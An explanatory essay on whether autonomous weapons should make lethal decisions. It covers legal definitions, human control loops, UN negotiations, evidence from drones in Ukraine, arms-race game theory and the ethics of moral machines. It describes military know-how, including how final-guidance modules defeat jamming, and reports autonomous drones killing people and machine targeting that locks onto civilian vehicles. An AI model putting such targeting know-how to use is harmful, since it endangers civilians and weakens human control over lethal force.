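# Should autonomous machines be trusted with life-and-death decisions in war?

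## What does it mean for a machine to decide who lives and dies?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have long used simple ones, such as landmines and the radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Newer designs travel, search for targets and attack a wider range of them, sometimes in places where civilians live. According to one Ukrainian industry account, drones with no operator killed Russian soldiers in a test in 2024. Some engineers and philosophers propose giving such weapons moral and legal rules to follow. Others want a ban, at least on weapons that target people. Much of the argument depends on what the machine does when it "decides" to attack.

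The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target, and probably does not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will come. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The US Defense Department uses nearly the same definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the US categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets,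 not on how sophisticated the technology is.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because even if the aircraft holds its own course, a crew on the ground picks the target and fires. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) imagines a drone that looks exactly like the remotely piloted American MQ-9 Reaper but carries software that lets it hunt for particular people and fire missiles at them.

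Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision program that points out objects to an operator but cannot act against them. Militaries call such tools decision-support systems. An operator who approves every suggestion without looking may not add much, but the weapon still can't attack without that approval.

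### Three arrangements of human and machine

Military writers place the operator in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a fighting force observes, gets its bearings, decides and acts.

With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each attack. The Reaper's crew works this way, as does a pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that uses its own navigation and radar to reach its target after launch. The pilot usually cannot see the enemy aircraft and relies on long-range radar data, but still decides whether to attack. Horowitz reports that nobody treats the missile as an autonomous weapon.

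With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. More than two dozen militaries have close-in guns that can operate this way. Horowitz explains that an operator normally identifies incoming missiles or planes and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires. In that mode the gun is an autonomous weapon because it can fire without human intervention, although the operator can still override it with a switch.

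With a human *out of* the loop, no person takes part after launch. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars. *Target Selection by Machines* (Aurel Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how it works. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

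The boundary between the last two arrangements is unclear. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. It questions whether a commander who can turn the gun off is really on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself, and a person is far less able than the machine to follow events and react. Many states want weapons to meet a standard they call "meaningful human control". An off switch gives someone that control only if they understand what is happening in time to use it. Other uses of these terms are also inconsistent. *Warfare* classifies a self-aiming rifle as "on the loop" although a human selects its target, which in American usage would make it only semi-autonomous.

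### What the law asks of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law (the laws of war) apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness put them out of action.

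Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule sets no ratio between the two, so someone has to weigh these unlike things on the facts of each case.

These prohibitions come with practical duties, known as precautions in attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose weapons and tactics to limit harm to civilians. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least.

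The facts that matter under these rules can change within minutes. A warship is a military target by its nature and remains one between the time a weapon is activated and the time it strikes. A house is a military target only in some circumstances, such as while fighters are using it, and a man with a rifle may surrender. The ICRC considers a general target profile workable for some objects that are military targets by nature, but difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the law when the targets are people.

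### The steps of one attack

An attack on an enemy air-defence radar can be divided into five steps: finding an object, identifying it as a hostile radar, judging whether the law permits an attack on it, choosing a weapon and firing. Armed forces divide the work more finely (dynamic targeting, the quick version of the process, runs find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), but five steps are enough to show that a machine can do some of the work autonomously while people do the rest.

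An army can delegate some of these steps and keep the others. Recommendation software does much of the finding and identifying and leaves the firing to people. With the AMRAAM, the pilot chooses the target and the missile pursues it. A close-in gun in automatic mode finds, identifies and fires at targets, though its crew chose the weapon when they switched it on. Horowitz also imagines a battle-planning system that would direct other robots and human units to particular attacks. Such a system would also choose the weapon.

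Judging whether a target is lawful is the difficult step because it involves several tasks. Sari, a professor of international law, divides the duty to verify a target into four. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide which legal category the object belongs to, and confirm that this particular object is the one the force will hit. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

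With the Harpy, people do the legal sorting before launch. They determine that active hostile radars are military objectives, compile the library of signals and set how confident a match must be. The munition then gathers the information, assesses the match and selects the emitter it attacks. Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that learns what types of target look like and compares them with the view from its seeker. This machine does more of the legal sorting, because it relies on visible features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. A vehicle's outline is weaker evidence of what the target is than a known military signal, which all but identifies the radar emitting it.

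### In what sense the machine decides

According to the ICRC, the Harpy does not decide to destroy the radar. In its view, the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack always belongs to a human being, and machine processes can perform only technical tasks. When users activate the weapon, they must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

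Sari objects that at activation there is no particular target to judge. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. When a weapon picks its own target, those facts are settled only after launch. If a human had to make every legal determination beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, but the ICRC would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restrict the rest.

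Sari seems right about the timing, but the ICRC's practical advice still holds despite the objection. The ICRC recommends tight limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of an attack. The tighter these limits are, the more a person can foresee and the less the machine has to decide.

So it is fair to say that the machine decides, in a modest sense. It selects which object the weapon hits, and when, by applying criteria that people set earlier, in more general terms and with less knowledge of the case than someone watching the target would have. Whoever compiled the Harpy's library judged that radars of a certain type are fair targets, but nobody judged the particular radar it hits. Horowitz points out that the Harpy will destroy a matching radar whether it sits on a military base or on top of a school. The weapon would be working as specified if it hit the one on the school,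 because the specification includes nothing about schools. A pilot can make the same terrible choice, but a pilot who notices the school can also call off the attack.

### Operational and moral autonomy

Philosophers often mean something more demanding by "autonomy" than engineers do. The philosopher Erich Riesen separates the two senses in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Operational autonomy is the ability to perform a task, such as finding and attacking a target, with little or no direct human help. Moral autonomy requires the "capability to choose life-guiding principles and goals", and an agent with that capability can be held responsible for its choices. The Harpy has a good deal of operational autonomy but no moral autonomy. Machines like it, Riesen writes, "inherit their goals from us", and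 when they kill the wrong people they have malfunctioned or made a mistake rather than committed a war crime.

Riesen, who favours developing these weapons, concludes from this that if a weapon only carries out judgements people made ahead of time, about what counts as surrender or how much collateral damage is acceptable, then whether it can do so reliably is an empirical question. That is a reasonable point about reliability, but it leaves open whether judgements made ahead of time are good enough for the situations the weapon will encounter.

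*Warfare* suggests that a morally autonomous weapon might debate the merits of its actions and seem to exercise free will, so one might ask why anyone else should be blamed for what it does. According to the entry, no such machine exists, and even the artificial general intelligence now in development may be just another weapon that selects and engages targets.

A moral machine, also called an artificial moral agent, is a machine built to apply moral or legal rules to its own actions without a human deciding each case. The Harpy does not qualify, because it matches signals and has no rule for holding back when a match would be wrong to attack. Sari describes a weapon that would come closer, programmed to disengage whenever a strike would raise a legal question beyond its abilities. Since any expected harm to civilians or their property calls for a proportionality judgement, such a weapon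 would often break off, which would make it less useful. It would still check its own conduct against a rule, but people would have written that rule and given the weapon its purpose. The word "agent" is therefore somewhat misleading, because a moral machine needs operational autonomy but can lack moral autonomy entirely.

### Why states have no agreed definition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They came close to a definition on 4 September 2026, when the treaty's expert group adopted a report by consensus. The group's chair described the adoption to a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology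 that can identify, select and engage a target with force, without intervention by an operator.

This is not yet a legal definition. In a United Nations transcript of the negotiations, the chair calls it "a working characterization", and Turkey states that it is descriptive, creates no new obligations and leaves future understandings open. In November the review conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

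Some of the difficulty in defining autonomous weapons comes from single words. The experts dropped "identify" from their draft in May 2025 and restored it in December. A bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, while the UN text uses "and". Read literally, the "or" could cover a homing missile, which engages its target without further help. "Select" is also ambiguous. Horowitz observes that if homing munitions select their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Sari would drop "identify" again, arguing that people and machines share the work of both identifying and selecting targets in any real attack.

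States also disagree about whether to classify the weapon or its use. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States described a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank itself. The 2026 text classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. However, the chair kept a version of the American distinction, separating attacks on a particular formation chosen by the attackers from attacks in which the weapon selects targets within a class. Weapons that select targets this way remain within the characterization.

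The word "lethal" does little to define autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, prefers to leave it out because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and with what effect, not on its design. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), kept a system within its description even when users employ it only to injure people or damage objects.

Governments have interests in how autonomous weapons are defined, because any future treaty would presumably apply to whatever its definition covers. A broad definition would include the close-in guns that navies have used for decades. A very narrow one, such as a French formula that reserves the term for systems able to change their own rules of operation, might cover nothing that any army now owns. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, while Austria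 asked for negotiations on a protocol, so the two have little reason to agree on a definition. The existing treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a definition that all the others accept.

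## Why do armed forces want weapons that need no operator?

Armed forces are short of people, enemies jam the radio links to remotely piloted machines, and some threats move too fast for a person to react. Commanders also want to field cheap machines in very large numbers, and governments want fewer soldiers to die. Most of these problems don't require a fully autonomous weapon. Often the machine only has to navigate alone, or steer itself through the last seconds of flight towards a target a person has already chosen.

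Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Drones cause roughly 70–80% of battlefield casualties there, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), an essay by a reporter who spent time with Ukrainian drone units. *Europe and Ukraine*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, cites an estimate by RUSI analyst Jack Watling that drones caused two-thirds of Russia's losses of tanks, vehicles and other hardware in a single year. Both figures are rough, and they partly reflect Ukraine's use of drones as a substitute for scarce artillery, which Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko describe in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025).

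People flew nearly all of these drones by hand. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements, equal to about 0.5% of that total. The casualty figures are therefore evidence for the value of drones, but not of letting them choose whom to attack.

### Too few people

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine. The Ukrainian military's central aim is to replace its own soldiers in direct combat with unmanned machines, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study, by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American drone makers.

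An unmanned machine can still need a full-time operator. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The attack kept soldiers out of danger, but people still had to steer the machines by remote control.

Autonomy might save labour by letting one operator oversee many drones. Suppose an army wants 1,000 drones in the air around the clock, and operators work eight-hour shifts. With one operator per drone, it needs 1,000 operators on duty and 3,000 altogether. With one operator per 20 drones, it needs 50 on duty and 150 altogether, a cut of 95%. But drones also need mechanics and launch crews, whose numbers depend on the size of the fleet. If the fleet needs 500 such people per shift either way, the total on duty falls from 1,500 to 550, a cut of 63%.

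Whether these drones must choose their own targets depends on timing. If each drone finds one possible target an hour, an operator with 20 drones has three minutes on average for each decision. If all 20 find something in the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each. So one operator can run 20 drones only if they fly and search by themselves, but can still approve each attack as long as the decisions don't come too close together.

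Good drone pilots are even scarcer. The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by hand while watching video from the drone's camera. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30–50%.

Automated final guidance makes up for much of this lack of skill. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch, and software then tracks the target in the video and flies the drone into it. CSIS puts the success rate at 70–80%, against 10–20% without such guidance. Bendett and Kirichenko, in their Lieber Institute article, report a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. The starting rates differ, perhaps because the two sources assume different levels of pilot skill. Novices gain far more from the software than experts do, and can learn to use it in as little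 as half an hour.

This guidance saves a lot of labour even though the pilot still picks every target. To hit 100 targets, an army needs about 670 flights at a success rate of 15% but only about 130 at 75%. These rates are somewhat uncertain because they come largely from interviews, including with companies that sell the equipment, rather than from controlled trials. A "success" can also mean a hit that disables a tank without destroying it.

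### Jammed radio links

A jammer broadcasts strong radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands or the satellite signals that give the drone its position. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each protecting a radius of roughly 200–300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt wider areas. Hills and buildings can also cut the link between pilot and drone, and Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones.

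Final guidance defeats the small jammers because the pilot locks the drone onto a target from outside the jammers' range, typically from about a kilometre away, and the drone needs no signal for the rest of the flight. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module that does this for around $50 to $100. Another product, the VGI-9, has a cruise-control mode that holds a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone, after which the pilot can take over again. Neither product has to select a target itself.

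Jamming makes weapons that depend on outside signals less effective. Over one two-month period, the share of Russian drones "lost" because of Ukrainian electronic warfare rose to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*. The hit rate of GMLRS, an American satellite-guided rocket, was nearly 70% in 2022 but often about 8% in 2025, according to Ukrainian data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming contributed significantly to that fall, though Russia also became better at shooting the rockets down.

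Autonomy is only one way to overcome jamming. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit better satellite-navigation equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

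The case for letting a machine choose its target is strongest when the target moves and no radio or cable link reaches the area where it might be. An army can send a drone to fixed coordinates without a link because a person has already picked the place. But to hit a rocket launcher that may have driven off, the drone itself has to search for it and decide what it has found.

### Threats faster than people

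An FPV pilot may see the video two to three seconds late. A truck moving at 64 km/h travels roughly 35 to 55 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen will probably miss. Final guidance solves this problem too, because the camera and the steering software are both on the drone.

In a mass missile attack, a crew has no time to approve each shot, so the close-in guns that defend ships have an automatic mode. The Fourth Law hopes to protect trenches in a similar way, with sentry drones that scan the sky, launch themselves at an approaching FPV drone and ram it or explode nearby. These weapons are useful only if they select their own targets. Their task is fairly narrow, since they defend a small area against flying objects.

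Speed is a weaker reason for autonomous attacks on the ground. The United States engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, according to an analyst quoted in *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report in Gulf News. That is one target every 86 seconds. The analyst gave this as an example of AI's growing use in generating targets. A person can still approve each strike when AI is used this way, though critics doubt how carefully anyone can do so at such a pace.

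### Cheap machines in large numbers

FPV drones often cost a few hundred dollars and can destroy a tank. A former Canadian officer told AI Frontiers that Ukraine's sea drones cost around $250,000 each and have sunk or damaged as much as a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Armies call the cost of a weapon compared with the cost of what it destroys the "cost exchange", and a side that wins it can keep fighting when its opponent runs out of money or equipment.

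Guidance lowers the cost of each hit. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. A person chooses the target in both cases.

Armed forces need more autonomy once they have more drones than pilots. Many developers want to meet this need with a swarm, a group of drones that share information and divide up the work without a pilot for each. A swarm needs autonomy to fly and coordinate, but not necessarily to choose targets, because a person could list them in advance. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms in Ukraine.

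### Soldiers' deaths

A government that loses many soldiers may lose public support for a war, so it has a political reason to send machines instead, though doing so may also make wars easier to start. Remote control already provides most of this political benefit, since a drone's pilot can stay away from the fighting.

Drone pilots are still in danger because they usually have to stay within range of their drones, and the enemy hunts them. In October 2024, Russian forces captured and executed nine Ukrainian drone operators in Russia's Kursk region. A crew that could launch a drone and leave at once would be safer. Autonomous navigation would be enough to hit a fixed target, and the drone would have to choose its own target only if the target were mobile.

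Fear of political backlash over casualties cannot be the motive everywhere. AI Frontiers describes Russia sending wounded soldiers, some on crutches, back into combat, yet Russia has gone at least as far as Ukraine in fielding drones that choose their own targets.

### Drones that chose their own targets

Around mid-2024, Ukraine tested ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" at the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The drones had no radio or video link and searched for targets themselves. "Everything it sees will be killed," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who described the test to *New Scientist* at a Ukrainian embassy press event. His account became public on 10 June 2026. Piloted drones flew over the area after the test and found "a couple of soldiers, one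 truck".

Kokhanovskyy is the only public source for this. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because officially the country fields no such weapons. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras, so the claim that they killed two soldiers is an inference from what operators of the piloted drones saw later. The accounts also do not establish how many of the ten drones hit anything, what they attacked first, or how they would have treated a civilian or a man trying to surrender.

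Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rule against fully autonomous targeting, and that he is building a 64-drone battery to intercept other drones that needs people only at the last step. The account could still be true, since a test with ten quadcopters was well within the reach of Ukrainian engineers in 2024. But it may not have been the first, because Ukraine claimed in 2023 that its drones were already hitting Russian targets without human oversight.

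The evidence for a Russian weapon called the V2U is better, because Ukrainian technicians have examined captured ones. Bondar (2026), a researcher at CSIS, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the drones lack the communications parts an operator would need to control them, but carry a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. They also appear to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and continues to use it despite civilian casualties. The missing parts are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but weaker evidence about how they chose their targets, since a drone without a radio could also fly to a preprogrammed location.

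### Doubts about the military value

Nobody repeated Ukraine's test. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded that it must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better, but Ukraine's rules could equally explain why the test wasn't repeated.

Later practice gives the sceptics some support. Two years after the test, pilots in Ukraine still flew drones by hand to the target area, and Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report on AI drones in a Norwegian engineering magazine, judged full autonomy perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, reported that AI could help with navigation and recognition under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

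Recognition software makes mistakes that a soldier might not. Camouflage, bad weather and fast movement can make it fail, and engineers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its disguises. Russian troops have attacked in civilian cars, and a Ukrainian soldier told AI Frontiers of cases in which AI guidance had locked onto a vehicle whether or not it was civilian. A drone unit commander interviewed by Bendett and Kirichenko thought it "probably unwise to entrust human lives to an algorithm" and would limit AI targeting to guiding munitions to coordinates that people had set.

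Other sceptics doubt that armies should rely so heavily on drones. Russia has the world's most formidable defences against drones, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, so Western forces that swapped artillery and aircraft for drones would be using the weapons Russia is best prepared to stop. Autonomy would answer part of this objection, because an autonomous drone can work without a radio link that Russia could jam. It would not help against the nets, extra armour and guns that also protect Russian vehicles and positions.

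This evidence suggests that final guidance has produced most of the measured gains, and that the further gain from letting the machine choose is still mostly a prediction. It does not rule out that full autonomy has military value.

### Must each side automate because the other will?

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons still think their country must build them. One Ukrainian pilot warned Bendett and Kirichenko that if Ukraine lagged, the Russians might get ahead, and "they do not care how many innocent people they kill". Mako similarly argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences.

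Game theory can make this argument precise. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep people choosing targets or let machines choose. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The first in each pair is the outcome's value to A, the second is its value to B, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people choosing | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people choosing** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
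| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B leaves the decisions to people, A does better by automating (4 instead of 3). If B automates, A still does better by automating (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had automated.

The result depends on the value of 4, which assumes that a side gains by automating alone. That assumption may not hold. If machines that choose targets hit decoys, civilians and their own troops too often, automating alone might be worth only 2.5. Then A's best choice is to do whatever B does. If p is the probability that B holds back, holding back gives A an average of 1 + 2p and automating gives 2 + 0.5p, so A should hold back if p is above two-thirds. In that case, the two sides could start a race to automate only because each fears that the other will.

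The value of 1 is based on the assumption that a side without such weapons would be badly exposed to them. But an army can defend itself against autonomous attack drones with nets, armour and automatic guns that shoot at drones. Those guns may be autonomous weapons too, but a country can build them without building machines that hunt people. If such defences raised the 1 above 2, and automating alone was still worth only 2.5, each side would do better to hold back, whether or not the other did.

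Rivals also meet more than once, so each can punish the other for automating. Suppose both hold back until one automates, after which both automate for good. With the original numbers, the side that automates first gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least one half, so a side that cares enough about the future will hold back.

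That calculation assumes that the other side notices a breach at once. If a breach goes unnoticed for four rounds, d has to be at least 0.84. Detection could well be slow, because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one, and Mako notes that a drone without a data link may leave behind no operator's log or video. A country that might not survive the war may also put little weight on later rounds.

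The argument that armed forces must automate to keep up with rivals is strong for defences against missiles and drones, which need to react faster than people can. It is weaker for weapons that hunt people, because it depends on an advantage that the war in Ukraine has not yet demonstrated. Rivals can also automate only navigation and final guidance and leave the choice of target to a person, as most Ukrainian units do now.

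### What the United States, Russia and China plan

The United States is reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that what matters is a system built to adapt.

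Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation from Congress, though according to the memo the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if none came. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission, which includes fielding "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Despite the command's name, that wording covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is also creating new career paths for robotics specialists, so it evidently doesn't expect to do without people soon.

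Russia has made AI and unmanned systems national priorities. In February 2026 President Vladimir Putin set up a commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. By 2030 the government wants to produce 130,000 large drones a year, and it expects demand for a million drone specialists, civilian and military. According to Bondar, Russian developers mostly adapt foreign AI models to practical uses rather than compete at the frontier. Some Russian promises have produced few results. Kronshtadt, a drone maker, has advertised swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones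 that circle before they strike).

China matters a great deal to the competitive argument, but those who invoke it often give few details. Bendett and Kirichenko write that China "certainly will not stop" developing autonomous weapons, without describing one. Mako lists it with the United States and Russia among the powers that tend to resist new binding rules because they want to keep their flexibility and military edge. In the war in Ukraine, China is mainly a supplier. Volunteers on both sides build drones from Chinese parts, China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, and Russian developers adapt Chinese AI models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. China can therefore influence how fast other countries automate, but its role as a supplier is not evidence of what its own forces intend to let machines decide.

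## What labour would a moral machine save?

A drone that flies itself to a target saves a pilot's work, but somebody still has to judge whether the law allows an attack on that target. A moral machine, which applies moral or legal rules to its own actions, promises to save that work as well. Critics doubt that this is the sort of work anyone should want to save. Their labour-saving argument runs as follows:

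1. Armed forces automate largely to save labour.
2. Judging whom to kill is labour too, and it is painful.
3. A moral machine promises to take that labour over.
4. The labour is valuable partly because people do it.
5. So the saving may cost more than it is worth.

The claim about why armies automate is empirical, and so is most of the claim about judging, since researchers can measure how long such decisions take and how they affect the people who make them. Whether a machine could take over the work is only partly empirical, because it also depends on what the work consists of. A machine that sorts targets correctly may not have done everything a conscientious officer does. The claim that the work is valuable partly because people do it is a moral one that no experiment could settle.

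The conclusion is only that saving this labour "may" not be worth what is lost. If the premises are true, something of value is lost when a machine judges, but they don't establish how much. A machine that spared a great many civilians could be worth that loss.

### From the factory to the battlefield

Christopher Coker, a scholar of international relations, compares war with factory work in *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'* (2013). He begins with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in China and which he expected to have a million robots by 2015. Its ideal worker was now a machine "that never goes on strike and never demands a wage hike". Coker thinks the same is likely to happen in war, because war and industry have developed together since the industrial revolution. He quotes Gordon Johnson, who led an American military team on unmanned systems, praising robots because they don't get hungry,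 aren't afraid, don't forget their orders and don't care if the soldier next to them has just been shot.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had made a similar connection decades earlier. In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected automation to end the demand for purely repetitive factory labour, and a new war to speed up the change. He feared a period of "disastrous confusion", but thought the loss of such dull work might be good in the long run.

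Wiener was more worried about handing over decisions. Schwarz (2025) writes in *On the new demise of ethics* that Wiener feared people would come to think it better to leave difficult moral choices to machines. In a 1964 passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), he asks what happens when people must repeatedly tell friend from enemy and leave the answer to "an inexorable machine". They would have to ask it the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it reached its answers. Someone who writes a target profile today is in a similar position. In his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener warned that people might not understand what a fast machine had done until long after it had finished, when criticism could no longer help.

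These worries are mostly about mistakes, so a machine that made very few would largely resolve them. The labour-saving argument, however, is meant to hold even for a machine that judges well.

*The Robots of Deon* (2026), a philosophy blog post, gives two reasons besides saving labour to want a moral machine: to reassure a public that has worried about runaway creations since *Frankenstein*, and to make war robots obey the rules of war. An army that cared only about saving labour could leave out the moral rules and send the weapon anyway, so the wish to save labour explains the demand for autonomous weapons better than it explains the demand for moral ones. The rules might still help save labour indirectly, by persuading people that it is acceptable to do without a human judge.

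### Hours, lives and conscience

A robot can save an army work hours, soldiers' lives or the burden of conscience. These savings come from different machines, though people often discuss them as if they came together.

| | Work hours | Soldiers' lives | Burden of conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remotely piloted drone** | Few or none | Many | None |
| **Drone that flies and searches alone, with a person approving each attack** | Most | Many | None |
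| **Moral machine that attacks without approval** | A few more | A few more | Possibly much of it |

In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 drones described earlier, letting the drones fly and search by themselves cut the number of people on duty from 1,500 to 550. Only 50 of those 550 were operators, who spent their time judging targets. Replacing them with a moral machine would bring the total down to 500, saving 50 jobs compared with the 950 saved by automating the flying and searching.

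A fleet that found more targets would need more people to judge them, so the share of labour saved by a moral machine could be larger. But lawyers, engineers and testers would have to write the machine's rules and keep checking them. This would offset some of the saving, so saved hours are a fairly weak reason to build one.

Saving soldiers' lives is not a much better reason to let a machine judge, since remote control already takes most soldiers out of danger. Remote control does not remove the burden of conscience, however. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* describes drone operators who face no physical risk but may still suffer "moral injury", the harm of judging that one has betrayed a deep belief about how a good person should behave. Of the three savings, relief from this burden depends most on letting the machine judge.

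### Are robots expendable?

The philosopher Thomas Simpson calls one benefit of sending robots instead of soldiers a "moral saving". Losing a robot matters less morally than losing a soldier, so an army that sends robots avoids a moral loss as well as a financial one.

Simpson doubts that an army can have this saving and still win a war against insurgents who hide among civilians. He argues that the army needs the civilians' trust to win, and that the most important kind of trust rests on expecting good character. Civilians have to believe that the soldiers will take them into account because the soldiers think it matters. A robot that merely follows rules has no such motive. If engineers ever built a robot that did, people could form relationships with it, care about it and hold it morally responsible. Its loss would then matter as a soldier's does, so it would no longer be expendable and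 the moral saving would be gone.

This dilemma assumes that anything able to act from good character also matters morally in its own right. In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan give a reason to doubt this, using a distinction from the philosopher James Moor. An "explicit ethical agent" represents moral rules and acts on them, while a "full ethical agent" also has consciousness, intentions and free will. On one common view, only a full ethical agent has rights, so an explicit one might behave well in almost any situation and still be expendable.

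Simpson could reply that behaving well is not the same as having a good motive, and that civilians living among armed robots have reason to care about the difference. Whether his dilemma holds therefore depends on whether trust requires a motive.

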